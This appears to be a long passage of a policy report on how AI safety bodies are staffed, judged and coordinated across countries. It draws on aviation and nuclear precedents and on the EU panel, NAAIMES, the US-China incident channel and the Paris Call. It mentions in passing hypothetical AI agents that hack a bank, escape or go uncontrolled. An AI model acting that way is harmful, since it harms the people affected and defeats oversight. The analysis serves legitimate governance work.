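A body can be fully independent and still be unable to judge the evidence. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work, or used to work, for the few companies that build them. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its research director. The EU's scientific panel includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such a history would leave a body unable to tell a good safety argument from a bad one, but if most members share the companies' habits of thought, the body may accept a bad argument because it is familiar.

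Under the European Commission's regulation, panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term, but earlier ties do not disqualify them. Most members work in academia, and others come from independent research groups such as Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased OpenAI models with the company's cooperation.

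Governments also wanted national representation on the panel. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, written while the Commission was still choosing the members, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, complained that member states had insisted on at least one expert from each country and on 80% of members (48 of 60) coming from Europe. Zenner doubted that every small country had a specialist in frontier AI, and wanted people who had uncovered models' abilities while working outside the companies that build them. The Commission eventually chose several professional evaluators and gave eleven seats to people from outside the EU and the European Economic Area, one fewer than the maximum.

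The rules contain much less about the panel's independence from the Commission. The Commission appoints the members and may renew their terms, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the panel, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, a post the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced in August. His dual role probably improves the office's science, but it also means that one of the people who could vote to alert the office works for it.

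Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of this sort. Members of the EU panel must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant facts about close family, and the secretariat publishes the declarations so that journalists and rival experts can look for patterns. But disclosure does not remove the conflict, and it can make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was too high exaggerated more if they disclosed this incentive, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The result may not fully apply to a scientific panel, since the volunteers were students and panel members can challenge each other's advice,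 but it is a reason not to rely on declarations alone.

Recusal means that a member with an interest in a decision takes no part in it. A former OpenAI employee can sit out an evaluation of OpenAI's product and still help with Google's, so recusal works well for decisions about one model, but it works badly for general rules. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations affects every large developer and all of their competitors, so every member with a stake in the industry would have to be recused, and the remaining members might be the least able to judge the threshold. The FDA has faced this problem with its advisory committees for decades, and it may waive a conflict when it needs an expert's knowledge badly enough. A waiver is defensible if the agency publishes the reason, but a body that grants many waivers is in effect relying on disclosure instead of recusal.

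In-house staff remove the conflict of interest most completely, at least while they stay. A salaried career official can read a company's safety case without worrying about what a client will think. But AI companies pay several times what governments do, and knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within about a year for anyone who no longer works with them. Staff who leave often have only AI companies to go to, which recreates the problem of the oil inspector. A waiting period before officials may join a company they have examined would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter some of the best recruits. Regular access to new models helps with both skills and recruitment, which is one of the less obvious benefits of the British institute's testing agreements.

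Committees with mixed membership assume that everybody has interests and try to balance them. India's expert committee includes both industry associations and academics. The EU keeps its stakeholders in a separate Advisory Forum, with members from academia, civil society and industry, and permanent seats for EU agencies such as the one for cybersecurity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Uuk reported that on 16 November the forum elected a co-chair from a Portuguese AI analytics company for its commercial members and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for the others. Mixed groups tend to negotiate, which takes time and is the wrong way to settle a factual question such as whether a model can help to make a pathogen. The EU's arrangement is better than India's in this respect because it separates the scientists from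 the interest groups and lets officials hear from both.

Civil-society seats bring in people who would bear the harm and have no commercial interest. They matter most for questions of value, such as how much risk the public should accept or whether discrimination belongs in a safety body's remit. Without such seats, the British decision to drop bias from the remit met little resistance inside the institution. Few organisations can spare a technical specialist for regular unpaid meetings, so an unfunded seat often goes to somebody who cannot follow the evidence or does not attend. Funding also raises questions about independence. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, also finances organisations that work on AI safety. Members from such organisations should declare their donors, just as academics declare consulting fees.

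The NTSB deals with the same shortage of expertise in a way that AI bodies could copy. Boeing knows its aircraft better than anyone else, so the board invites it to join investigations of them as a "party", along with the airline, the unions and the FAA. The parties' specialists help the board's investigators establish the facts. Parties may submit their own view of the cause, but only the board's staff write the analysis and only its members vote on the conclusion. Parties who abuse the arrangement can lose access to investigative information, as Boeing did in June 2024 after one of its executives gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation into the MAX 9 door panel.

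An AI body could use company engineers in the same way, to explain logs, reproduce a failure and correct misunderstandings, and then send them out before deciding what the failure meant and which protocol should change. The body would need enough in-house staff to notice when a party is steering the inquiry, perhaps two or three specialists for each type of danger. Companies would also have to care about being excluded. Boeing wanted to stay in the investigation because the board would publish its findings with or without its help. An AI body cannot threaten to exclude a developer if it needs that developer's permission to see the model.

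## How to tell whether a body works

Powers and independence enable a body to improve safety rules, but a body with both can still change nothing. A body that revises the rules for high-impact AI is effective if people suffer fewer or milder harms than they would have without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so judging the body's effectiveness means comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

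Analysts can estimate a body's effect fairly well when the harm is frequent. Turbulence injures airline passengers and crew every year, so after a change in cabin procedures analysts can check whether the injury rate falls. Disasters are too rare for this. Suppose some kind of AI disaster would happen once every 20 years on average, and a body halves that rate. The chance of getting through the body's first 20 years without a disaster is about 61% with the body and 37% without it, so 20 years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the body helped. Analysts would need roughly 400 years of data to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

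Governments often found safety bodies after disasters, which makes it harder to tell whether the bodies work. An unusually bad run of accidents tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so a body founded at the worst point gets credit for an improvement that would probably have happened anyway.

### Measures that stand in for effectiveness

People can't see the harm a body prevents, so they judge the body by things they can count. Each of these measures can mislead, sometimes because the body intends it to.

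| Measure | What it shows | How a body could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Update lag | How long an event takes to change a rule | Count an announcement as the change, or rush out trivial amendments |
| Share of recommendations adopted | Whether anybody acts on the advice | Recommend only what the recipient already plans to do |
| Recurrence | Whether the same failure happens again after a rule change | Classify the later failure as a different kind |
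| False alarms | How often the body restricts something harmless | Stay silent, or claim that every alarm prevented a disaster |
| Cost | What the rules take from companies and the public | Count only the body's own budget |

The share of recommendations adopted is probably the easiest measure to inflate. In November 2026 Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare intrusion, but these do not create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The same government had earlier announced, in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Government response to myGov user audit*, that it had "agreed to, agreed in-principle or noted" all ten recommendations about its online services portal. Yet it would not fully accept the experts' advice to protect the portal in legislation and change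 how it is funded, according to Brookes in *myGov audit response kicks funding decision down the road*. Noting a recommendation does not commit a minister to anything, so a fair count would include only recommendations that have been carried out.

Counting false alarms can make a good body look bad, so it is better to compare their cost with the harm prevented. Suppose one AI system in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. Among 1,000 systems, the test flags about 51, and about 50 of those are safe, so 98% of the alarms are false. If each false alarm costs a company $2 million in delay, the total is $100 million, while a 90% chance of stopping a $1 billion disaster is worth $900 million.

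Targets can also be too loose to be informative. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021), a US government progress report, lists the FAA's 2020 target for deaths on American airlines as 5.7 per 100 million people on board and the result as 0.76. In each year from 2016 to 2020, the target was at least seven times the actual figure. Yet one crash can push the figure past the target. The 64 deaths aboard the airliner that collided with an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 amount to about 6.4 per 100 million, above the 2020 target, since American airlines carry about a billion people a year.

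A measure becomes less informative once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a market where AI companies invest in whatever raises their benchmark scores. Keeping the test questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers set many of the model's numbers by hand and offer the results only as hypotheses, but the results are a reason to doubt that a body's overseers could solve the problem by keeping their criteria secret. Using several measures together is safer, because a body that shortens its lag with trivial amendments will usually see the same failures recur.

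### Australia's update lag

Australia's response to the Medicare intrusion is an unusually good case for measuring the update lag, because in November 2026 the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show when most of the steps happened. The table starts from 18 June, the date the government uses.

| Stage | Ended | Days taken | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
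| OpenAI detects the intrusion | 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 | 55 |
| OpenAI notifies the government | 10 September | At least 29 | 84 |
| The government reviews the case and accepts the recommendations | 10 November | 61 | 145 |
| The government introduces a bill | 2027 | At least 52 | At least 197 |

The official figure of 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email, repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, seems to mix an American date with an Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, and the email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, which makes 83 days. One day does not matter here, but it would under a 72-hour deadline, so a reporting law should specify which time zone applies.

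The documents also help show how much time a deadline could have saved. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the company knew for at least 29 days before it emailed the government. Under a rule like New York's, which requires a report within 72 hours, the government would have heard by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before the email. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The institute, which would advise on any change to the rules, heard 93 days after the intrusion.

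The final lag depends on which event counts as the rule change. If acceptance of the recommendations counts, it was 145 days. HeadTopics reported that Albanese expected national AI standards to settle how companies must notify by the end of 2026. A government that wanted to report a short lag could measure to that point, which would give 196 days or fewer. But companies will have no legal duty to notify until parliament passes a bill. If it did so on 30 June 2027, the lag would be 377 days, and AI companies would have replaced their leading models several times by then.

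The timetable has also slipped since the intrusion came to light. In September the plan was to introduce the bill before the end of the year and pass it early in 2027, The Insider reported. By November the government planned to introduce it in 2027, according to The Standard.

The incident does not account for the whole bill. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, recorded Albanese's promise in July to legislate AI standards early the next year, two months before OpenAI's email. Without the intrusion, Australia would probably still have had an AI bill in 2027, perhaps without a reporting duty or a new criminal offence. Only those additions can plausibly be attributed to the incident, so the lag is worth measuring only for them.

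### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

American aviation has perhaps the best record of turning evidence about accidents into fewer deaths. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and in 1997 the government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it. Its members include the FAA, NASA, manufacturers, airlines, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. AeroSafety World (2007) published an account of its method by Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part:

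1. Analysts build a baseline of accidents from 1987 to 1996, covering fatal accidents and others that destroyed an aircraft, and assign each to one type.
2. The team starts with the types that kill most people. These were crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground, accidents during approach and landing, and loss of control in flight.
3. For each type, a joint group of experts works through accident reports, sets out the chain of events, and proposes and scores possible remedies. The first group studied ten accidents and produced 106 remedies.
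4. Another group asks whether each remedy is technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, achievable on schedule, possible without a lengthy regulatory process, and acceptable to the public.
5. A permanent data team ranks the surviving projects by how much risk they would remove for their cost, which it calls "return on safety".
6. Senior officials with authority to commit their organisations agree on who will do what, by when. The data team then tracks whether they do it.

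The ranking in step 5 weights each accident by its severity. In an invented example, accident A scores 1.0 because everybody on board died, and accident B scores 0.2. A new cockpit display would have halved the chance of A without affecting B, so it removes 0.5 units of risk. Better training would have cut the chance of A by 10% and the chance of B by 90%, so it removes 0.28 units. If the display costs $50 million and the training $10 million, the training ranks higher because it removes almost three times as much risk per dollar.

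By October 2007 the team had approved 65 projects and its members had completed 40 of them, or 62%. The rate would be different if it were measured against the more than 600 possible remedies the groups had considered. They merged the best of these and dropped the rest as impractical or poor value, so the approved list held only measures that members were already willing to carry out.

The data team estimated that the plan had cut the risk of death by 73% by the end of fiscal year 2007. It put the cost to government and industry at $540 million over 13 years, and the saving in accident costs at more than $670 million a year. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives the better-known figure, an 83% fall in fatality risk for US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008.

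The 73% is the team's estimate of how much of the risk in past accidents the projects would remove. The team had helped to choose those projects, and it based the estimate largely on the accidents they were designed to prevent. The estimate can be accurate about those accidents and still miss new kinds of accident. The 83% is the fall across the whole industry, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed. NHTSA (2016), a US government document on lessons from aviation for road safety, attributes the fall to the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

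One of those regulations shows how hard it is to divide the credit. In 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to install equipment that warns crews of high ground ahead, and it gave them until 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft. CAST had backed the same equipment. The order and CAST could each be credited with preventing the same crashes, and the FAA might have issued the order without CAST. Such crashes were also already rare in the United States before CAST's projects took effect, which TR News credited to complete radar coverage and older compulsory warning devices.

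Chance probably explains part of the fall too. The baseline includes nearly all of the bad run of the mid-1990s, though averaging over ten years dilutes it. A baseline from a safer decade would have left less room for improvement. Even so, luck and new aircraft are unlikely to explain all of a fall of about four-fifths, because the remedies addressed the specific kinds of crash that had killed most people. The evidence supports the view that the remedies helped, but the size of their effect is unknown.

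The team's next goal was a further 50% cut between 2010 and 2025, and since few airliners were crashing, it had to rely more on incident data. The collision near Washington showed that such data can go unused. Investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near Reagan National Airport more than 15,000 times since 2021, Air Freight News reported. Nobody had used the data to change the route, and lawmakers from both parties asked why the FAA had failed to act for years. Aviation leaders have since brought CAST and its counterparts for private aircraft, helicopters and drones into one U.S. Aviation Safety Team, partly to reduce duplication, according to Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team*.

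Countries that want to copy the arrangement can follow *Guidance Material for New Collaborative Safety Team (CST) Implementation*, published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. It recommends chairs from both government and industry, a measurable target, and a ban on using members' data for punishment or oversight. It describes the purpose as producing voluntary improvements, not new regulations. In the United States, however, FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the team identified and can increase surveillance of an airline that has not.

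### Peer review in nuclear power

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, where the operators had never heard of the earlier event, and part of the core melted. In December 1979 the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to make sure that lessons from one plant reached the others.

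About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants, who can tell a well-run control room from a poor one. The team watches the work for about two weeks, lists weaknesses and gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives hear one another's ratings at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer takes them into account in setting premiums. The institute also sends every plant an analysis of significant events elsewhere.

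Peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the nuclear regulator, the NRC, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then pressed the owner's board for changes in leadership, and the company's leaders left the following year.

American reactors have run much better since 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor to fewer than one, and plants that had produced under 60% of their potential output now produce about 90%. No American reactor has had a severe accident in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. At the rate the NRC estimated in 1982 from near misses, there would have been between 8 and 20. Probably the plants became much safer and the estimate was also too high, as the industry argued at the time.

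It is unclear how much credit INPO deserves, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years and competition in electricity markets later gave owners a strong reason to avoid breakdowns. Peer review can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed it. INPO's ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how often plants had trouble after a good rating.

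### What is known about AI bodies

AI bodies are too young to have a comparable record. The nearest thing to a systematic comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It assessed how prepared 24 countries are to deal with the risks of advanced AI. Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and contributors came from companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent.

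The assessors answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public documents dated up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators in six dimensions, then used fixed rules to place each country in one of five tiers, from S (best) to D, for each indicator. They treat the top two tiers, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements", and they publish no overall scores or rankings.

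| Dimension | Share of assessments in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator (countries out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation (7) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting and near-miss sharing (6) |
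| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Governments have been better at setting up institutions than at learning from failures. Sixteen countries have stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six have them for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. About 40% have such arrangements for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards.

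The scoring rules suggest that learning is even rarer than this. A country can reach the second tier for updating standards if it has published standards, takes part in the international standards committee and has a work plan. No question covers whether an incident ever changed a standard. A country can reach the same tier for incident response with an emergency plan, rules for coordination between agencies and one exercise, even if it has never published a review of a real incident.

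Other scoring rules lower the results. To reach the top two tiers for incident reporting, a country must have published a record of handling a specific case, so a country with a good system and no incidents can't reach them. A "no" means only that the assessors found no evidence, which lowers the scores of governments that work in private. The gap between institutions and learning is too wide for these problems to explain, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

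The assessment mainly measures preparation. It does not show that people in countries with many top-tier ratings suffered less harm from AI, and no study has yet shown that any AI body reduces such harm.

### From aviation and nuclear power to AI

In the absence of direct evidence, people often argue from the older industries. The argument usually takes something like this form:

1. Standing bodies helped to make aviation and nuclear power safer.
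2. They could do so because failures gave frequent feedback, the technology was stable enough for lessons to stay useful, and companies shared an interest in safety.
3. AI offers the same conditions.
4. Similar bodies would therefore make AI safer.

The records of CAST and INPO support the claim about the past, with the uncertainty already described. The main dispute is whether AI offers the same conditions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties and rivalry between states. Scholars in the smaller group on domestic safety regulation, who draw on reactors and aviation, are quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven methods. Selection may explain part of that optimism, since Hatz looked for works that use the analogy, and scholars who think it useless have less reason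 to write one.

Frequent feedback is the condition that AI could most easily meet. American airlines make more than 11 million flights a year, and AI systems handle far more tasks than that. Developers have already disclosed dozens of small failures. But a misbehaving agent, unlike a plane crash, can go unnoticed for months, and most countries have no system for collecting this feedback. For catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, there may be no feedback until the first disaster.

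AI most clearly fails the condition of stable technology. An airliner stays in service for 25 years or more, so a lesson from 1990 still helped the team that studied it in 1998. AI companies replace their models within months. Hatz lists the speed of AI among the differences that researchers raise most often, and suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than scholars can study it. A body that took ten years to complete 40 projects, as CAST did, would spend much of its time fixing models that had already been replaced.

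Some lessons still apply after the models they come from are replaced. The Medicare case exposed the need for a monitored inbox, which exists whichever model is running. A body could adopt the older methods for failures involving people, permissions and procedures, and rely on new tests for what the models themselves can do.

AI companies only partly share the interest in safety that airlines and reactor owners have. Those industries learned that one company's accident frightens every company's customers and brings regulatory pressure on the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic show signs of the same interest, since both have said they would welcome a legal duty to report. But American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another to run reactors. AI companies compete for the same customers, and their products' weaknesses are commercial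 secrets. They also disagree about how dangerous their products are, and Hatz's sources contrast this lack of consensus with the response to the bombing of Hiroshima. A plane crash also kills the airline's own customers, whereas many victims of AI misuse will have no connection with the company that made the model.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because learning that an old method would fail in a new field is also a lesson. That is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the argument needs. Ord, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can observe how the 1980s would have gone without INPO. The older industries give good reason to try particular methods in AI and watch the results, but not much reason to expect an 83% fall in any outcome.

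### Features of bodies with good records

Several features recur in the bodies with good records, but a feature that is also common among failures does not explain success. For example, cooperation with industry helped CAST choose remedies that airlines would adopt, but the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling until 2010, was also close to its industry. Each feature's rating in the table therefore depends partly on whether there is a contrasting case.

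| Feature | Where it recurs | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent analysts | CAST, the NRC's precursor programme, the National Transportation Safety Board | Moderate |
| Protection for those who report | Aviation Safety Reporting System, CAST, INPO | Good for the number of reports, weak for harm avoided |
| A regulator that can step in | The FAA behind CAST, the NRC behind INPO | Moderate |
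| Scheduled reviews | Influenza vaccines, the Montreal Protocol | Good for keeping rules current, moderate for harm avoided |
| A duty to answer recommendations | National Transportation Safety Board | Weak to moderate |
| A baseline and follow-up | CAST, the NRC's precursor programme | Weak |

Part of the case for permanent analysts comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had none of its own and stopped work when its members lost their posts. In aviation, the expert groups disbanded after each study, but the data team stayed and could still tell whether airlines had done what they promised.

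Judging by aviation's confidential system, protecting people who report problems clearly brings in reports, but the experience of American hospitals and the collision near Washington showed that it does not make anyone act on them.

Peach Bottom is the best single piece of evidence for having a regulator in the background. INPO gave the plant similar criticism before and after the NRC acted, and only the later criticism led to a change in management. But this is only one plant, and the shutdown would have alarmed the owner's board even without INPO.

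American transport law introduced a duty to answer the safety board's recommendations at the same time as it made the board independent, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. CAST could not have estimated its progress without a baseline, but the case for having one is mostly logical because there is no similar team without a baseline to compare it with.

From January 2027, frontier developers will have a much shorter deadline in New York than in California for reporting almost the same incidents. Comparing what each state learns, and when, may give researchers better evidence on deadlines. The comparison will be imperfect, because a company that has already told New York has little reason to delay telling California, and each state may receive only a few reports a year.

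## Coordination between countries

New York and California can compare their reports because both regulate the same companies. Most governments have no leading AI developer on their territory and little power over one abroad. In the Medicare case, the harm was in Australia, but the records that revealed it belonged to a California company, which notified Canberra weeks after learning of it. At a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley discussed a hypothetical case in which a laboratory's agent hacks a Barbadian bank. She thought the laboratory should pay and that her government should be able to cut off the model, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Barbados could pass such a law, but a company with no office there could ignore the fine, and officials would need the company's logs to prove the case.

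Countries also differ greatly in how well they can respond. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Governments can coordinate their committees and technical groups by sharing science, warnings or rules. Sharing science means agreeing on how to measure a danger, and governments give up little by doing it. A warning about an incident or threat can embarrass the country that sends it, or reveal what its intelligence agencies know. Shared rules limit what each country's legislature can decide. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, seldom join the same arrangement.

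| Arrangement | What countries share | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Science | Member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel | Science | Voted against its list of members | Voted for it |
| US-China incident channel | Warnings | Party | Party |
| Paris Call | Mainly warnings and test results | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories |

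### The network of institutes and the scientific panels

Safety institutes and similar offices from ten jurisdictions formed a network in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

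The main work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, has been joint testing. In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three ordinary benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Each team recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, so that members could discuss how those choices affected the scores. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

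Differences in test settings affect whether rules work across borders. Suppose two countries restrict any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous abilities. If their institutes use different settings, the same model might score 46% in one and 54% in the other. Only one country would then restrict the model, even though both had followed their own methods correctly.

The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, about 20 months after the network began. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is meant for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. The listed topics do not include what a member should do, or whom it should tell, when a test reveals a dangerous model.

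The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for governments. Independent experts write it, and it makes no policy recommendations, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. According to the second full edition, published in February 2026, AI progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. The report's writers had already found a yearly edition too slow and issued two shorter updates in late 2025.

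The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and presents yearly reports to a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the panel "the world's early warning system", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. Because it reports once a year, the panel can warn about trends but is poorly suited to warning about sudden incidents, such as an AI agent escaping. Its membership is broader than the network's, which changes what it notices. A recent panel brief stressed the importance of testing models in local languages. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reported that panel member Vukosi Marivate said models perform worse, and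 may be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). China's foreign ministry confirmed both the next day, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

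The announcement of the US-China channel for AI incidents gave no starting date. It also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. A few days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the next step would be shared protocols for the most serious threats. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* lists his examples as uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government.

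Agreed protocols for using a hotline matter more than the hotline itself. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a better model. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, Swedish technicians detected the radiation before the Soviet government announced the accident. Governments then negotiated the convention in five months, and both superpowers signed it. It requires a country to warn others immediately of a release that could reach them, and to report details including the time, place and nature of the accident. Under a similar convention for AI, countries could report which model was involved, what it did, which systems it reached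 and whether it is still running.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The first signatories included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). They also included ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four research and civil-society groups.

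The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended the meeting, but none of their countries is on NTV's list of signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, however, counted Japan as a signatory. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

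The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models that would draw on the network's work. Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The text is weaker on warnings, where the signatories will strengthen alerts about serious incidents and "study" a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

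The Paris Call is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about most of the promises, because it is hard to tell whether a company has "strengthened" its alerts. But the signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a single public repository, and by November 2027 anyone will be able to see whether it exists and which companies are missing from it.

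### How aviation changes its rules across borders

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has been revising shared safety rules since the 1940s. A new or amended standard goes through these steps:

1. A government, an industry body or ICAO's own staff proposes a change, and a technical panel of specialists drafts it.
2. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 experts, reviews the draft, and ICAO sends it to every member state for comment, usually for three months.
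3. The commission revises the text and passes it to ICAO's council, where 36 states sit. Adoption needs a two-thirds vote.
4. The council sends the standard to all members. It takes effect unless a majority of them register disapproval within a set period of at least three months.
5. Any state whose own rules will differ from the new standard must notify ICAO, which tells the other members.

An ICAO member can decline to follow a standard, but it must openly notify others of the difference. A pilot or a foreign regulator can then find out where a country's practice departs from the common rule. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, an adjustment binds even the governments that voted against it.

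Countries mostly comply with ICAO's minimum standards because they want their aircraft to fly abroad. The 1944 convention that founded ICAO obliges states to accept one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if these meet the standards. In January 2014 the FAA judged that India's aviation authority fell short of the standards, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the authority's rating in April 2015.

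ICAO's process for updating standards is slow. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished in March 2014 with 239 people on board. In November 2015 ICAO's council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track large aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes. The standard did not apply until November 2018, more than four and a half years after the disappearance, although nobody seriously disputed the need for it. ICAO's audits have also repeatedly found countries that neither follow a standard nor tell ICAO that they depart from it.

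### What an AI version would need

The register of differences is the easiest part to copy because it needs no treaty. With a few staff, NAAIMES could publish a table of how each country defines a frontier model, what it counts as an incident and how soon a developer must report one. Governments could see, for example, that a model can be above the EU's compute threshold but below California's, and companies could look up their duties in one place.

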